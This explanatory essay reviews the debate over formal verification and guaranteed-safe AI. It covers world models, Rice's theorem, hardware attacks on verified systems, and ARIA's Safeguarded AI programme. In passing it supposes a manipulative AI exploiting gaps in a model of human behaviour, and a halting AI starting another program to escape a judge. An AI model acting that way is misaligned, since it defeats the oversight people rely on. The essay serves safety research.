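*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could establish that the software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs, but not that the landing would succeed or that every transistor would work. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. Removing every software bug would then be well worth doing, but it would only lower the failure rate from about 50% to 40%.

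He also thinks the most worrying dangers are too complicated to model. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect someone, he argues, scientists would have to simulate the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so simulating one for a year would take about 10<sup>18</sup> times as much work, even if human cells were as simple as that one and never affected each other.

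The simulation would also have to start from measurements of a real body. Scientists at Google spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would produce 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson expects AI to help find proofs but not to help with models and measurements, at least until it is so advanced that the help comes too late. Language models have since become much better at writing proofs, but better proofs don't supply the measurements.

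Hatfield-Dodds makes the same objection to DNA proofs more bluntly in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, and estimates that such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

A reader of Dickson's essay objected that he had chosen an unnecessarily hard version of the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers wouldn't need to simulate a human body to prove that a machine rejects every sequence on a list. The objection is fair, but the narrower proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed, and new pathogens are one reason people worry about AI in biology.

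Omohundro replied to Dickson that simulation is only one way to prove something about a physical system. His example is a weight on a spring. If *m* is the weight's mass, *v* its speed, *x* its distance from the resting position and *k* the stiffness of the spring, its energy is

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

Without friction or outside forces, *E* never changes. The first term can't be negative, so *x* can never exceed √(2*E*/*k*). With an energy of 2 joules and a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the weight stays within 20 centimetres of its resting position. The proof covers all future time and doesn't require calculating where the weight will be at any moment.

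He also pointed to bridges, which engineers build with confidence by following design rules tested against theory and experience. A computer could check a proof that a new design follows those rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced this to less than 0.4%. But bridge engineers choose the materials and shapes, and can avoid any design they don't know how to analyse. Nobody designed the human body to be easy to analyse, and nobody has found a quantity like the spring's energy that would limit what a new virus can do to it. Omohundro's reply is therefore much stronger for machines than for the people they affect.

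Yampolskiy quotes a more basic doubt from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that existing theories are reliable under many conditions, and that the specification can forbid the AI from leaving those conditions. New physics is probably a minor worry in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics alone.

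Seshia and colleagues explain why the surroundings are so hard to model, even for a self-driving car. Engineers who verify a printer's software know exactly which signals can reach it. A car's designers can't list everything that might appear on a road, and they know little about how other road users will behave. Engineers usually deal with such uncertainty by assuming that the surroundings can do anything within wide limits, then proving the system safe in every case. But if an oncoming driver may swerve at any moment, there is no safe way to drive on a two-lane road, and the verifier will report a great many collisions that would hardly ever happen. If the designers assume that oncoming drivers stay in their lane, they can prove much more, but the proof won't apply when somebody swerves.

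Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people with a set of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction. A critic commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann's defence of the approach, asked how anyone could construct such a set for human psychology. If the set includes every possible reaction to a sentence, a chatbot can't safely say anything. If it leaves out some reactions, a manipulative AI may find them.

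The advocates also have a reply to the charge that they promise the impossible. Dickson describes them as seeking failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé answered that this is inaccurate, because a specification may allow a small probability of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues show how doubts about the model can enter the calculation. If the world model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, and the AI provably obeys the specification for *n* steps according to the model, then it will really do so with probability at least

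(1 − *ε*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *ε* = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000.

The same reasoning makes very strong promises hard to justify. In the DNA example, suppose there is a 1% chance that the world model is badly wrong about this kind of molecule. The model's estimate of one in 5 million then adds almost nothing to the total risk, which could be as high as 1%. To justify a limit of one in a million, scientists would need to show that the model is wrong less often than that. By the 3/*n* rule, this would take about three million predictions without an error, unless they had another good reason to trust the model.

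Dalrymple and colleagues also reply that any AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would have to understand the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But a verifier has to rule out every harmful plan, while an attacker needs only one to work. The AI's understanding might also be in a form that people can't read, and Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They add that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a real advantage because other people can then challenge the assumptions, though explicit assumptions can still be false.

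### Trusting the hardware and the checker

A proof checker can be small enough for people to read in full, and independent teams can write their own and compare the results. Hardware is harder to trust. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. In one well-known attack, a program reads the same row of a memory chip so often that bits in a neighbouring row change. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents can't rule this out, because the program can do it using only reads that it is allowed to make.

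Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend proofs to the hardware. A protected chip would have sensors for temperature, magnetic fields, radiation and other signs of tampering, and would erase its secret keys if it detected tampering. They would like a proof that the chip detects every physically possible attack, but they list this as a problem that still needs research. They also recognise that an attacker could deliberately trigger the erasure to disable the machine.

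Dickson adds that a proof describes a particular design, and a customer can't easily tell whether a machine matches it. The factory might have made a mistake or added a backdoor, and a customer using a chatbot over the internet doesn't see the machine at all. Someone would have to inspect the hardware and source code continually. AI companies are unlikely to allow this, and it could create new security risks. The need for inspection weakens the claim by Dalrymple and colleagues that parties who don't trust each other could all rely on the same proof. They could rely on it for a program that each of them compiles and runs, but if the program runs on someone else's computer, they would still have to trust the owner or the inspectors.

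Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme would also need every maker of sufficiently powerful hardware to take part, because it is meant to stop dangerous AI from running anywhere. Omohundro accepts that the period before such a system exists would be the most dangerous, since an unsafe AI could use ordinary computers that don't check proofs.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Even with perfect hardware, a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953 limits what a verifier can do. No procedure can decide correctly for every program whether its behaviour, as opposed to its code, has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that nobody can verify whether a general AI's goals match human ones.

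The proof shows that a perfect checker would solve a problem known to be unsolvable. Suppose there were a perfect checker for the rule "Never approve a loan larger than the price of the house". To find out whether a program P ever finishes when given an input *w*, a programmer could write a program Q that runs P on *w*, discards the result and then approves a $2 loan for a $1 house. Q breaks the rule if P finishes and never approves anything if P runs forever. Checking Q would therefore show whether P finishes. But Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so the perfect checker can't exist.

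The theorem still allows engineers to build a particular program together with its proof. The loan rule, for instance, is easy to prove for a program that compares the two amounts before every approval. A cautious company could also use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs that it proves safe. The checker would reject some safe programs, but their programmers could rewrite them in a form that is easier to check. When people raise the theorem, Omohundro replies that engineers don't have to verify software in general, because they can design their own to be verifiable. The seL4 kernel shows that this works for ordinary software. This approach helps less with a trained network, because nobody chose the weights with a proof in mind.

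Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, apply the same idea to AI. They want developers to start from a finite set of operations proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety. They also want every AI to reach a final state after a limited number of steps. An earlier version, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), explains why stopping matters. An ordinary network always finishes processing an input, so a "judge" program can inspect the output and substitute a harmless one if necessary. An agent made by running the network in a loop may never stop, so the judge may never get a final output to inspect. A counter that stops the loop after a fixed number of steps prevents this.

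Stopping isn't enough by itself. A program could take a number *n*, run P for *n* steps, and approve the $2 loan only if P has finished by then. This program stops for every *n*, but whether it ever breaks the rule depends on whether P finishes. Developers therefore have to limit the size of the input too, as Melo and colleagues do in their main example. If the input has *L* bits, someone could in principle test all 2<sup>*L*</sup> inputs, though a language model has far too many possible prompts for this.

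Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the question answerable in principle but not necessarily in practice, and that an AI that always stops may still be unsafe. For example, it might start another program that keeps running. The judge program also needs an exact definition of acceptable output. Their title claims too much, because Rice's theorem was never the main obstacle. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have finite memory, but developers of a system with a limited number of steps still have to define harm and carry out the proof.

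### What engineers can specify now

Engineers can already state many useful requirements exactly. One is memory safety, which means that a program reads and writes only the memory reserved for it. Attackers commonly take over computers by exploiting programs that break this rule.

| Requirement | Exact statement | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program uses only memory reserved for it | The chip changes stored data by itself |
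| Access limits | An agent opens only files on an approved list | The list includes a file it shouldn't |
| Isolation | Two programs exchange data only through approved channels | Information leaks through the hardware, or an approved message is harmful |
| DNA screening | The machine makes nothing on a list of pathogens | A new pathogen isn't on the list |
| No harmful advice | None agreed | People disagree about what counts as harm |
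| No misinformation | None agreed | A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone misdescribes it |

Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to specify that nobody can enter a computer without valid credentials. A computer proven to meet this specification would block many attacks, but it would still admit someone who had tricked an employee into revealing a password, because the password would be valid. The specification is exact because it refers only to things inside the machine. The requirements that people haven't agreed how to state depend on what happens to people outside the machine.

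The largest public programme inspired by Dalrymple and colleagues' ideas on guaranteed safe AI has moved towards exact requirements. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, started the programme, called Safeguarded AI, in 2024 under Dalrymple's direction. ARIA originally planned to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in fields such as energy, and so build agreement that powerful AI should be used only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

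In November 2025, the agency cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, so they would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. As a first demonstration, he suggested a formally verified firewall to protect connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the internet.

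Ammann has since taken over as director. She reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026, that £18 million intended for the cancelled work went to tools for writing and checking proofs. She says the programme also changed direction because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. It now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for widely used software and hardware, including systems that contain AI agents, as well as code on millions of Android devices.

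After these changes, the programme no longer counts on an agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers. The changes were made partly because of faster progress in AI, and they don't show that guarantees for whole systems are impossible. Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to produce verified software, though he doesn't see it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

People will still have to review the specifications and assumptions, so Ammann's plan includes research on tools that find hidden assumptions and on ways for the people affected to decide which risks are acceptable. Dickson raised the problem of how an outsider can know that a proof is about the system they are using, and the plan treats this as unsolved. The programme is due to end in late 2027.
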